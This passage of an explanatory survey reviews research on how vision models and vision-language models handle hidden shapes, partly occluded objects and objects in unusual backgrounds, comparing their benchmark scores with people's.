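| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.8% / 3.6% | 3.6% / 3.6% | 100% / 96.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 1.8% / 1.8% | 5.4% / 3.6% | 100% / 100% |

Scores near zero in the middle column mean that the models consistently answered that the cat or the word was not there. Random answers to the follow-up question would be right about half the time, and always answering yes would be right every time.

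Larger models did no better on full-size images. Qwen2-VL-72B, which has about ten times as many weights as Qwen2-VL-7B, found one word and one object, while the smaller model found one word and two objects. Telling the models in the prompt to zoom out or adjust the contrast didn't help, and neither did showing them solved examples.

Shrinking works because it averages neighbouring pixels. Reducing a picture from 1,024 pixels across to 64 turns every block of 16 by 16 pixels into one pixel with roughly their average colour. A lit window and the dark wall around it merge into a medium grey. Details smaller than a block disappear, but a letter that stretches across half the city remains as a broad pattern of light and dark. Adjusting the brightness or contrast leaves every window in place, and Li and colleagues found that it almost never helped.

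They blame a flaw in the design of the models, which they say favour meaning over basic visual processing. But the same models can recognise these shapes very well in shrunken pictures, where the distracting detail is gone. The models seem to struggle with finding the right scale rather than with recognising shape. People have an advantage because they can move back from a screen, while the model receives the picture at one size.

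HC-Bench suits this remedy unusually well because the image generator worked from a simple pattern of the hidden word or object, and averaging the pixels recovers something close to it. Shrinking a photograph of a stage wouldn't reveal a lamp above the frame. The test also contains only pictures with something hidden in them, so it can't measure how often a model would report a hidden cat in an ordinary landscape. This is a real risk once the questioner has suggested there is a cat.

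A later experiment suggests that shrinking pictures doesn't help every model. *Now You See the Hate* (2026), a study of hateful symbols concealed in pictures, ran HC-Bench on Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller relative of the Qwen models above. The model scored 17.0% on the original pictures and only 2.7% when they were 64 pixels along the longer side. Its score rose to 98.2% when the researchers questioned it about seven differently processed versions of each picture. This isn't directly comparable with one attempt on one picture, because seven versions give a model more chances to find the answer. Surprisingly, this model, with two billion weights, did better on the originals than one with 72 billion. It seems more likely that the two groups asked or scored the questions differently than that the smaller model is better at recognising the hidden content.

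Experimenters helped a newer model with a related task by processing the pictures first. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 630 pictures of classic optical illusions. Models tend to give the memorised textbook answer instead of one based on the picture. The researchers prepared each type of illusion differently, for example by isolating colours or adding reference lines, and took a majority vote over five answers. The model scored 90.48%. These illusions contain no hidden shapes, so the score can't be compared with the results on HC-Bench.

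In all three studies, the experimenters chose how to process the pictures and knew what kind of difficulty to expect. A model with a tool for cropping and resizing could make the same changes itself, but it would first have to recognise that the street scene might contain something else. The models in HC-Bench failed at this step, even when the question named the hidden object.

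## Recognising partly hidden objects

Shrinking a picture in HC-Bench makes the hidden shapes easier to see because they are all in the picture. When a pedestrian stands behind a parked van, the legs are missing from the picture, so no change to its size can reveal them. A viewer has to recognise the pedestrian from the head and shoulders, and may also have to work out where the rest of the body is.

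The usual measure of difficulty is the share of the object that the camera can't see. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, a test for simulated robots, call it occlusion severity:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{visible}}}{A_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{full}}$ is the number of pixels the object would cover with nothing in front of it, and $A_{\text{visible}}$ is the number that still show. If a cat would cover 2,000 pixels and a curtain leaves 600 of them in view, the severity is (2,000 − 600) / 2,000 = 0.7.

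The formula treats all pixels alike. The cat's severity is 0.7 whether the 600 pixels show its face or a patch of its back, although the face is much easier to recognise. An ordinary photograph doesn't show the object's full area, which is one reason many researchers paste an occluder onto a picture of a whole object.

Besides naming a partly hidden object, a viewer may have to complete its shape, for instance by working out whether the cat is sitting or standing, or count objects that are out of sight, such as cups behind a box. A viewer who sees only the tail can name the cat but can tell little from it about the cat's posture. A program can overlook or misread what is visible, or draw the wrong conclusion about what is hidden. The hidden quill in the 2014 audit could lead to both errors.

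### When most of the object is missing

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed 21 people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles. Many pictures contained only scattered fragments of the object, as if seen through randomly placed holes. Each picture appeared for between 25 and 150 milliseconds, and the viewer then picked one of the five categories.

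With about 35% of the object visible (a severity of 0.65), people identified it correctly 80% of the time. With about 10% visible, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In some trials, a burst of visual noise immediately followed the picture. The noise hardly affected recognition of whole objects, except at the shortest display times, but it made fragments much harder to recognise. People apparently keep working out what the fragments show after the picture disappears, which fits the theory that the brain processes such pictures repeatedly. They also did better when a black surface visibly covered part of the object than when the missing parts were absent.

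AlexNet and several newer convolutional networks did about as well as people on whole objects, but worse when less than 40% of the object was visible. Tang and colleagues then added a Hopfield network to AlexNet. This older design stores patterns and recovers them from incomplete versions. They stored AlexNet's internal description of each whole object, a list of 4,096 numbers. Given the description of a fragment, the Hopfield network repeatedly recalculated each number from all the others until the numbers stopped changing. This raised accuracy on fragments to 57%. When they fed in visual noise after only two rounds of calculation, accuracy was 37%, so interrupting the network had an effect similar to interrupting people.

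The comparison with people is limited because the network stored a pattern for each whole object, so it may have retrieved a known object instead of making sense of an unfamiliar one. The rest of the picture was also blank, so it contained no misleading evidence.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, covered parts of 500 vehicles with objects that could mislead. They pasted two to four irrelevant objects, such as animals and furniture, over each vehicle. Occlusion severity was between 0.6 and 0.8 in 77% of the pictures. The networks had trained on unobstructed vehicles and chose among five categories (aeroplane, bicycle, bus, car and motorbike). Twenty-five people typed the name of the object, with unlimited time and without knowing the categories.

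| Viewer | Nothing hidden | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 93.3% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| AlexNet with a Hopfield network | 77.7% | 46.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues' part-based network | 92.9% | 67.0% |

The 93.3% score for people is too high. Zhu and colleagues excluded 5,359 typed answers, about a fifth of the total, that fitted either none of the five categories or more than one. Counting them all as wrong would lower the score to about 73%, but that would be too low, since a network forced to choose from five labels can't give an unusable answer. People also saw a red box around the vehicle, which the networks apparently did not. Even so, 73% is higher than any network's score.

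The Hopfield network raised AlexNet's accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on images with plain masks, but did not help on images with pasted objects. Zhu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a plain mask mostly removes evidence, while a cat in front of a car adds evidence for the wrong object by activating the parts of the network that respond to fur.

These are mainly errors of perception. People could name the vehicles, so the visible parts contained enough information, and recognising a car from a wheel and a door doesn't require working out what the rest looks like.

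### A separate model for the thing in front

A classifier could discount the cat in front of the car if it had some way of finding out that the cat isn't part of the car. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, designed a network called CompositionalNet to do this. It works in five steps:

1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the picture into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers describing each position.
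2. The program compares each list with a dictionary of patterns that are common in the training pictures. Many of these correspond to recognisable parts.
3. For each class and viewpoint, an object model gives the probability of each pattern at each position. For a car seen from the side, tyres are likely near the bottom and unlikely near the top.
4. An occluder model gives the probability of each pattern in random pictures that contain none of the classes. It is the same at every position, because an occluder can be anywhere.
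5. At each position, the program keeps the score of whichever model fits better, and adds up the results.

For class $y$, the final score is

$$s_y = \max_m \sum_p \max\left(E^m_{p,y},\, O_p\right)$$

where $E^m_{p,y}$ is how well the object model for viewpoint $m$ fits position $p$, and $O_p$ is how well the occluder model fits it.

In this invented example, a picture has four positions and a litter bin covers the third. The scores are log probabilities, so they are negative, and a score closer to zero means a better fit. The occluder model's score is −4 at every position.

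| Class | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 (bin) | Position 4 | Object model alone | With occluder model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −1 | −1 | −9 | −1 | −12 | −7 |
| Bus | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −11 | −11 |

With the object model alone, the bus scores higher overall, although the car fits better at every position except the one with the bin. The occluder model replaces the −9 there with −4, which gives the car the higher total. The program also maps the positions where the occluder model scored higher than the object model, which shows roughly where the bin is. This doesn't require anyone to mark occluders in the training pictures.

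Kortylewski and colleagues report that CompositionalNet recognised partly hidden vehicles much better than ordinary networks did, both in photographs with real occluders and in pictures with pasted ones, even when it had trained only on unobstructed vehicles. Training ordinary networks on partly covered pictures had a limited effect. A longer paper with the same main title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), found improvements with three underlying networks. It also describes how such a network can become more robust, either by learning features that change little when something covers part of the object or by locating the occluder and discarding it. Networks that did both performed best.

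Vehicles suit this method well because they are rigid and have parts in predictable places. A cat can curl up, so it is harder to predict where its paws will be.

### Why patches may help

A vision transformer has no separate model of occluders, but its design may provide some of the benefit of having one. If a grey box exactly covers half of a picture's patches, the other patches enter the first layer unchanged. Self-attention weights the patches according to the picture, so training can produce a network that largely ignores the grey ones. In a convolutional network, a filter at the edge of the box mixes box and object, and later layers spread the mixture across a wider area.

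According to *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024), Naseer and colleagues found in 2021 that transformers cope better than convolutional networks with plain occluders that line up with the image patches, and attributed this to attention shifting towards the visible parts. But such occluders are especially easy to handle because they leave every patch either completely covered or completely clear.

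### Real occluders and pasted ones

Kassaw and colleagues ran a broader comparison with IRUO ("Image Recognition Under Occlusion"), a collection of about 88,000 pictures of 23 kinds of object, such as parrots, tigers and zebras. The pictures come from videos in which real objects pass in front of one another. All the networks had been trained on ImageNet and then on IRUO pictures with nothing hidden.

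Twenty people each labelled 200 pictures from a smaller set of 552. The program asked them a series of questions, starting with broad categories, so that they didn't have to memorise 23 labels. The table compares these people with five of the 14 network versions on the same 552 pictures. Swin and ViT are both vision transformers, and this version of Swin was trained on blends of two pictures.

| Viewer | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
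|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ViT | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

Swin comes so close to people that the difference could be due to chance. Each level had only 184 pictures, which gives Swin's 77.2% a margin of error of about six points. Kassaw and colleagues also removed the two people who did worst, which raises the human average slightly.

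Most of the gap between people and the older networks exists even when nothing is hidden. VGG-16 was 19 points behind people on fully visible objects and about 25 points behind when more than half of the object was hidden. On the full test set, all the networks lost accuracy at roughly the same rate as more of the object was hidden. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that making a network better at recognising ordinary pictures will also improve it on partly hidden objects, but they caution that the pattern may not hold everywhere.

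CompositionalNet came last, behind even VGG-16. Kassaw and colleagues think this is because IRUO is much more varied than the vehicle pictures used to develop CompositionalNet. They trained the model themselves, so their training choices may also have contributed, especially as it did poorly even when nothing was hidden. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume the 2020 gains on vehicles apply to other objects.

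To test whether pasted occluders are a fair substitute for real ones, the researchers also covered the unobstructed pictures with boxes and cut-out objects. The next table gives accuracy on the full test set when more than half of the object was hidden. DeiT is another vision transformer.

| Occluder | Swin | DeiT | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 86.8% | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Real object | 59.7% | 56.8% | 46.8% | 47.7% |
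| Pasted object | 73.1% | 73.6% | 41.3% | 35.4% |
| Black box | 78.9% | 76.6% | 54.0% | 25.8% |
| Box with zebra stripes | 75.4% | 41.1% | 40.5% | 15.6% |

The networks' ranking was similar for all the occluders, so Kassaw and colleagues consider pasted ones good enough for telling which network is better. Pasted occluders are a poor guide to how accurate a network will be in use, however. Swin's accuracy fell by about 10 points with a black box and by 30 with real occluders.

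Some of this difference may come from the pictures themselves. The pasted occluders cover objects that were originally in clear view, while real occluders tend to appear in crowded scenes. The scores on real occluders may even be too high, because the object in front is sometimes of the same kind as the target. If one parrot partly hides another, for example, a network can give the right answer by recognising only the parrot in front.

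The ViT column shows that a model that cuts pictures into patches doesn't necessarily tolerate missing ones. On pictures with black boxes, ViT did much worse than the convolutional ResNet-50. DeiT has almost the same design as ViT, but its developers trained it on more heavily altered pictures, which probably explains much of the difference between them. A problem in how ViT was retrained for this test could also have contributed.

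### Fences, stripes and camouflage

The image classifier Swin has more trouble with objects behind a fence or leaves than the amount hidden would suggest. Kassaw and colleagues covered pictures with either solid grey boxes or thin grey lines and grids, and compared Swin with five people. With boxes, Swin did nearly as well as people even when much of the object was hidden. When lines and grids hid 70–90% of the object, Swin trailed people by about nine points more than it did with boxes.

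The same happened with small squares in place of the lines. Squares of four pixels or less reduced Swin's accuracy, relative to people's, more than squares of eight or 16 pixels. Swin's patches are typically four pixels across, so larger squares can cover whole patches and leave others clear, whereas smaller ones put some of the occluder into almost every patch. This supports the explanation of why transformers tolerate missing patches and shows the limit of that tolerance. Each experiment used only five people and about 250 pictures, so the exact size of the gap between Swin and people is uncertain.

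The colour of the occluder also affects recognition, in different ways for people and networks. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew horizontal stripes over half of each object in 80 ImageNet pictures. The stripes were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the background. In the human test, 165 people saw a striped object for 150 milliseconds, then an unstriped one, and judged whether the two were the same kind of object. They were right 93.0% of the time with no stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with background colours.

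Older convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black stripes and best with stripes in background colours. This is possibly because black stripes add strong edges that a convolutional network can mistake for features of the object, while stripes in background colours add weaker ones. Two of the three transformers resembled people, but the effects were small. The number of pictures was also small, and for people, only stripes in background colours gave results that differed reliably from those with black stripes.

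King and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on pictures partly covered with coloured patches. On test pictures with such patches, it scored 65.7%, compared with 62.3% when trained with black patches and 61.6% when trained without any covering. Training with one kind of occluder helped little with another, which may be why Kortylewski and colleagues found that this sort of training had limited effects.

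### Questions about the part that is out of sight

Vision-language models can answer questions about the hidden part itself. Liu, Gao and colleagues (*Beyond the Visible*, 2025) used this to build O-Bench, a test with 1,365 pictures and 4,588 multiple-choice questions. They started with photographs that showed the target in full view, then used an image generator to make a plausible occluder as a separate layer and placed it on top. This way, they knew exactly what the occluder hid. They discarded pictures that looked unnatural or in which the target was no longer recognisable.

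The researchers tested 22 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen, the newest from mid-2025. Three volunteers each answered 500 questions. The table shows results for GPT-4o and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Type of question | Example | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is in front | Does the sailboat partly hide the building? | 50% | 76.8% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
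| Whether anything is hidden | Is the bottle partly hidden? | 50% | 72.6% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Complete appearance | Which description fits the whole sign? | 25% | 53.5% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
| Reasoning about the whole | How many tyres does the truck have? | 25% | 34.2% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| Amount hidden | What share of the van is hidden? | 25% | 26.3% | 32.5% | 79.0% |
| Average | – | 35% | 52.7% | 62.2% | 89.6% |

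Errors on the first two types are failures of perception, because these questions are only about an occluder in plain view. The other three types also require inference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 to 20 points below people on the first two types and 25 to 47 points below on the rest, so inference seems to be the bigger problem. However, a model that doesn't detect the occluder may also describe the sign as if nothing were missing, and O-Bench doesn't separate these errors from failures of inference.

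Liu and colleagues identify three patterns in the mistakes. The first is that models too rarely report that something is hidden. When an object was partly hidden, most of the open models reported it less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. When they misjudged how much was hidden, they chose too low a figure 61.1% of the time. That imbalance is fairly mild, since random answers would probably err in both directions about equally often.

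Models also get worse at inferring an object's complete appearance as more of it is hidden. On questions about complete appearance, the average accuracy of all 22 models was 57.3% when less than 20% of the object was hidden and 36.8% when at least 40% was. People would presumably also do worse on the harder pictures, but Liu and colleagues don't report human scores by how much of the object was hidden.

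The models' third weakness is judging quantities. They averaged 27.3% on questions about how much of an object was hidden, barely better than guessing. The possible answers were only five percentage points apart, such as 5–10% and 10–15%, so a model could estimate the amount reasonably well and still choose the wrong answer. Reasoning questions with numerical answers were also harder than other reasoning questions, but only by five points (34.1% against 39.1%).

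Larger models didn't always do better. InternVL3, an open model, averaged 51.2% with 38 billion weights and 51.0% with 78 billion. Letting a model reason before it answered helped more than increasing its size, adding about five points for each of the three models tested both ways. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for identifying which object is in front from 72.6% to 82.1%, but made almost no difference to its score for judging whether anything was hidden. These scores can't be assumed to apply to the models of late 2026, although SpatiaLab's 2026 error analysis still lists occlusion among the recurring problems.

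### Counting behind a black box

*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives models a task that makes it easier to tell seeing from inferring. Each picture shows objects in a regular pattern, such as bottle caps in rows, with a black box over some of them. The model has to count all the objects, assuming the pattern continues behind the box. The test has 924 photographs and 1,250 simple drawings of dots or squares, and every picture also comes in a version without the box.

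For each picture, the error is the gap between the true number $t$ and the model's answer $a$, as a percentage of their sum:

$$\text{error} = 100 \cdot \frac{|t - a|}{t + a}$$

The published figures are averages over all the pictures.

GPT-4o counted 23 bottle caps in a picture of 19. The published error is the difference divided by the sum of the two counts, which gives 4/42, or 9.5%. GPT-4o's answer is 21% above the true count, so the published percentages look smaller than most readers would expect.

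| Model | Photographs, no box | Photographs, with box | Drawings, no box | Drawings, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% | 6.6% | 11.7% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 17.6% |

GPT-4o's errors on the photographs were nearly as large without the box, so they were mostly failures to detect visible objects. On the drawings, where the objects are few and clear, the box added almost four percentage points to an error of about 6%, so inferring the hidden objects was a larger part of the problem. Three students who counted the objects in 100 pictures of each type with the box had errors of 3.8% on photographs and 0.9% on drawings.

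The models also received some of the missing information as text. A list of the visible objects' positions reduced errors considerably, which confirms that the models had trouble finding or counting objects in the picture. Adding the hidden objects' positions also helped, so the models had failed to infer those too.

CountGD, a program trained to count visible objects, had an error of 10.3% on the 149 photographs with a box that weren't in its training data. It cannot infer hidden objects, yet it did better than all four vision-language models. Those models improved when Pothiraj and colleagues gave them CountGD's count, but they still did worse than CountGD alone. Their estimates of the number of hidden objects therefore introduced more error than they removed.

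### Reaching for something behind a box

Robots have to find a partly hidden object precisely enough to pick it up. For LIBERO-Occ, Li and colleagues made 2,000 versions of existing simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl into a drawer, by placing an extra object between the camera and something the robot needed. Occlusion severity was often high, and it was at least 0.8 in the hardest quarter of each group of tasks.

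The paper tested five existing vision-language-action models and a new one that first generates a picture of how the scene might look from the robot's wrist. The table shows how often the new model and four of the existing ones completed the task using only the main camera.

| Model | Original tasks | All hidden versions | Object to grasp hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
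| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8% | 48.0% | 35.2% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 40.7% | 28.9% | 67.5% | 13.4% |
| π-0.5 | 90.0% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 67.9% | 9.7% |
| UniVLA | 88.3% | 57.1% | 47.8% | 81.9% | 28.0% |
| With imagined wrist view | 90.8% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 91.3% | 35.4% |

Hiding the object to grasp reduced success far more than hiding the destination. A robot can drop a bowl anywhere inside a drawer, but it has to close its gripper in the right place. OpenVLA-OFT, the best model on the original tasks, lost almost half of its success rate, so a high score with everything in view did not predict how well a model would perform with objects hidden.

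Some of these failures may have nothing to do with recognition, because the added object is also an unfamiliar obstacle. Li and colleagues don't report a control in which it stands to one side and hides nothing. They did check that the arm could still complete each task by replaying a recorded sequence of movements, but this doesn't show that the main camera's picture contains enough information to guide the arm. No people attempted the tasks from that picture.

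Missing information clearly explains a large part of the drop. When the models also received the real view from the wrist camera, their success rates rose by 22 to 46 points on the hidden versions, but only by two to eight on the original tasks. The generated wrist view also helped, although it contains no new information about the scene. In a smaller trial, it raised UniVLA's success rate from 55.3% to 62.0%. In those additional cases, the main camera's picture had contained enough information to work out where things were, but UniVLA had failed to infer it.

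## Objects in unusual settings

If a program labels a rowing boat in a supermarket car park as a car, the car park probably caused the mistake. The surroundings probably also explain why ViT-3B labelled an upright hammer as a shovel, but nobody can prove the cause of a mistake from one picture. Experimenters therefore keep the object the same and change its surroundings.

### Swapping the background

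In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, vehicles and insects, with 450 test pictures each. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. They used a program to cut each object out along its outline, then pasted it onto the background of another picture, either from the same class or from a random one. They also made a version without the object by removing the whole rectangle around it and filling the picture with repeated strips of the remaining background.

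The table shows the accuracy of two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on pictures from the nine classes.

| Test picture | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on another background of its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

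The network trained on nine classes classified 43.6% of pictures correctly with no object in them, about four times the rate for guessing. The size of the missing rectangle may explain some of this, since insects and vehicles tend to fill different amounts of a photograph. A network trained only on cut-out objects, without backgrounds, still scored about 23% on background-only pictures.

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of the wrong background by comparing the last two rows. Both contain pasted objects, so any damage from cutting and pasting should affect them equally. The difference is 6.0 points for the network trained on ImageNet and 14.3 for the other. Comparing random backgrounds with the original photographs would have shown a loss of 19.9 points for the first network, but 13.9 of those were already lost when the object was moved to a suitable background. Studies of pasted objects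 without such a control can easily exaggerate the effect of context.

The researchers also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead. One insect background did this to about half of the objects that weren't insects. These figures are alarming if somebody is choosing backgrounds to fool the classifier, but they are a poor guide to its performance on ordinary photographs, because few people choose backgrounds for that purpose.

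They also found that networks trained on the original pictures need the background to classify about 35% of them. They counted a picture as needing its background if the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. Some of those failures must come from the cutting and pasting, so 35% is probably too high.

Networks depended less on context as they improved. Among five networks trained on the nine classes, the accuracy gap between suitable and random backgrounds was 22.0 points for the least accurate network and 13.0 for the most accurate. The better networks were also slightly better at classifying backgrounds alone, so they had learned more about both objects and backgrounds. Training on objects with random backgrounds reduced the dependence much further, raising accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points. It also lowered accuracy somewhat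 on the original pictures, where the background is a useful clue.

### Measuring how wrong a background is

A dog is more surprising on the seabed than in a kitchen. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) puts such differences on a scale. Its dataset contains 12,321 cut-out objects to paste onto 1,137 ImageNet backgrounds. People removed the original object from each background with the help of software that fills in the gap.

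The scale comes from the classifiers themselves. In a network's final layer, labels for similar-looking things tend to have similar rows of weights. With $u_i$ and $u_j$ for the rows of two labels, the distance between them is one minus their cosine similarity:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

In an invented example with two weights per label, "sorrel" has the row (3, 4), "ox" has (4, 3) and "toaster" has (4, −3). The distance from sorrel to ox is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, and the distance from sorrel to toaster is 1 − 0/25 = 1. A toaster in a field where a horse stood therefore counts as a much greater mismatch than an ox there. The researchers averaged such distances over ten networks, after adjusting for differences in scale.

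Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. Every model's accuracy fell steadily with distance, by about 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant. The trend remained when they controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, for how abruptly the picture changed at the pasted edge. CLIP's training on captions didn't remove its dependence on context.

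Nobody has checked whether people would rank the mismatches in the same order. Measuring distance by word meanings instead changed the shapes of the curves. On some backgrounds, accuracy rose rather than fell as the object became less related to the scene. These backgrounds were more often human surroundings than natural ones, perhaps because a living room can contain almost anything.

The researchers also looked for where the right answer got lost in one vision transformer. They applied the final layer to each patch separately, which gave every patch its own label. In some of the failures, many patches had the object's label but the network's answer for the whole picture was wrong. The right label was nearly always a close runner-up, among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. The researchers tested a simple rule that switched to the runner-up if the two scores were close, the labels were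 not too similar and the patches supporting the runner-up formed a tighter cluster. Across 75,000 pictures, the rule corrected 4,277 such failures and made 456 right answers wrong. The researchers chose its settings on the same pictures, so it might work less well on new ones. It also wouldn't help with most of the errors that distant backgrounds added, because few patches had the object's label in those cases.

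### The elephant in the living room

An out-of-place object can also disrupt recognition of the things around it. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) started with a photograph of a living room in which a leading object detector had found the chairs, books and a cup. They pasted in an elephant from another photograph and moved it around. In many positions, the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Elsewhere in the room, it missed a cup and a book and labelled a chair a couch, although the elephant wasn't touching them.

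To find out how common this is, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. At each position, they matched the detector's boxes for the original objects with its boxes from before the pasting. They scored each old box by its overlap with the new one, or as zero if the box had disappeared or its label had changed. They counted the position as affected if the average score fell below a threshold.

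| Positions included | Average below 0.5 | Average below 0.95 | Average below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other | 6.7% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers nothing | 4.5% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

Most of the disruption is simple occlusion, where the pasted object covers other things. The bottom row shows the effect at a distance, and its size depends on the threshold. An average below 0.5 means the detector has lost or relabelled a large part of the scene. Losing one cup in a room with ten objects would lower the average only to about 0.9, so the 4.5% figure leaves out many small errors, while the 22.4% figure includes positions where a few boxes only shifted by a pixel or two.

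Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause is what they call feature interference. To label an object, a detector collects measurements from a rectangle around it, which also includes some of what is behind and beside the object. Each measurement also depends on a wider area of the picture, some of it outside the rectangle.

In one test, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the rectangle around the cat didn't change the label. Blanking out the parts of the rectangle that weren't cat as well changed it to "cat", so the visible part of the animal was enough to identify it. Filling the area outside the rectangle with random noise then changed the label to "dog". The test covers only one cat, but it clearly separates the influence of what is inside the rectangle from that of what is outside.

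Another possible cause is the detector's final clean-up step, which deletes any box that overlaps too much with a more confident one. If the elephant hides a chair, the chair's box disappears, and a box it had suppressed can return. That box may then suppress another, so the effect can spread across the room.

Pasting an object into a photograph leaves abrupt edges that hardly ever occur in an unedited one, and the researchers say these may have confused the detectors. One of their experiments supports this. When they copied an object from a picture and pasted it elsewhere in the same picture, similar errors appeared. A second cow beside the first is hardly unusual, so unusual combinations can't be the whole explanation. Some of the new errors did still depend on the surroundings. For example, part of a cow near a television was labelled a "remote".

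### Photographs from people's homes

Real photographs avoid the problem of pasted edges. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A program randomly selected the kind of object, how to turn it, which background to put it on and where to hold the camera. A picture might show a chair lying on its side on a bed, photographed from above. The dataset contains 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also have an ImageNet label.

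On these 113 kinds of object, six classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40–45 points lower than on ImageNet's own photographs. They ranged from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5 (2018). The later ones did better on both tests, but the gap remained large. The objects were mostly centred and unobstructed, so occlusion doesn't explain the gap.

ObjectNet shows that the difficulty also occurs in photographs that weren't made by cutting and pasting. Backgrounds may not be the only cause, because the objects' rotations and the viewpoints are also unusual. A home photograph may also contain many other objects that a classifier could name instead.

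Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, made this last point and tested it. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in the 18,574 pictures from the 113 shared categories and showed the networks only what was inside. Accuracy was 10–15 percentage points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole pictures, and 20–30 points higher than in Borji's own test on whole pictures. The second comparison is fairer because the same code produced both scores. The networks had done worse in his whole-picture test than in the original study, possibly because he didn't average over altered copies of each picture. His most striking example was bananas, where accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

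Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object and removes other objects that the classifier might have named, so the improvement can't all be attributed to context. Even with the boxes, classifiers still did much worse than on ImageNet, and Borji considers many of the pictures hard for people too. A revised version of *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that its networks also did clearly better on ObjectNet with Borji's boxes.

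Cropping too tightly can lower accuracy, however. Volkov and colleagues cut 96,051 labelled objects out of ImageNet's validation pictures. Accuracy was about ten points higher when each crop extended until it met the next object's box. They left out objects whose boxes overlapped with others, which may account for some of the gain. Still, it makes sense that a network trained on whole photographs would do better when the crop includes some of the object's surroundings, especially if they are typical.

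Whatever the right crop size, the 40–45 point drop on ObjectNet was measured on networks from 2018 or earlier, so it can't be used to predict how a model from late 2026 would do.

### When people make the same mistakes

In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built scenes in a 3D simulator so that they could change one thing at a time. A mug could stand on a kitchen table, hang in the air above it, appear in an unlikely room or be enlarged to four times its size. The simulator draws objects, lighting and edges together, so no object is pasted into a scene. The dataset has 15,773 test images of 36 kinds of household object.

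Hundreds of online participants saw where an object would appear, then saw the picture for a fifth of a second and typed a word for the object. They were more accurate with normal surroundings than with plain grey ones, particularly when the object was small. They were less accurate when objects floated or appeared in unlikely places. When a small object did both, they did much worse than with no surroundings. Accuracy also fell when an object was enlarged, even though larger objects should be easier to recognise, because everything else in the room stayed the same size.

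The researchers published exact scores for an older set of pasted pictures covering 55 kinds of object. The table shows the results for objects about four degrees wide, roughly the width of two thumbs at arm's length.

| Viewer | Original photograph | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene | Almost no surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | 66.0% | 38.8% | 62.0% |
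| CRTNet | 91.5% | 87.3% | 51.1% | 76.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.1% | 53.2% | 39.0% | 42.9% |
| DenseNet, object only | 67.1% | 62.3% | 55.4% | 67.1% |

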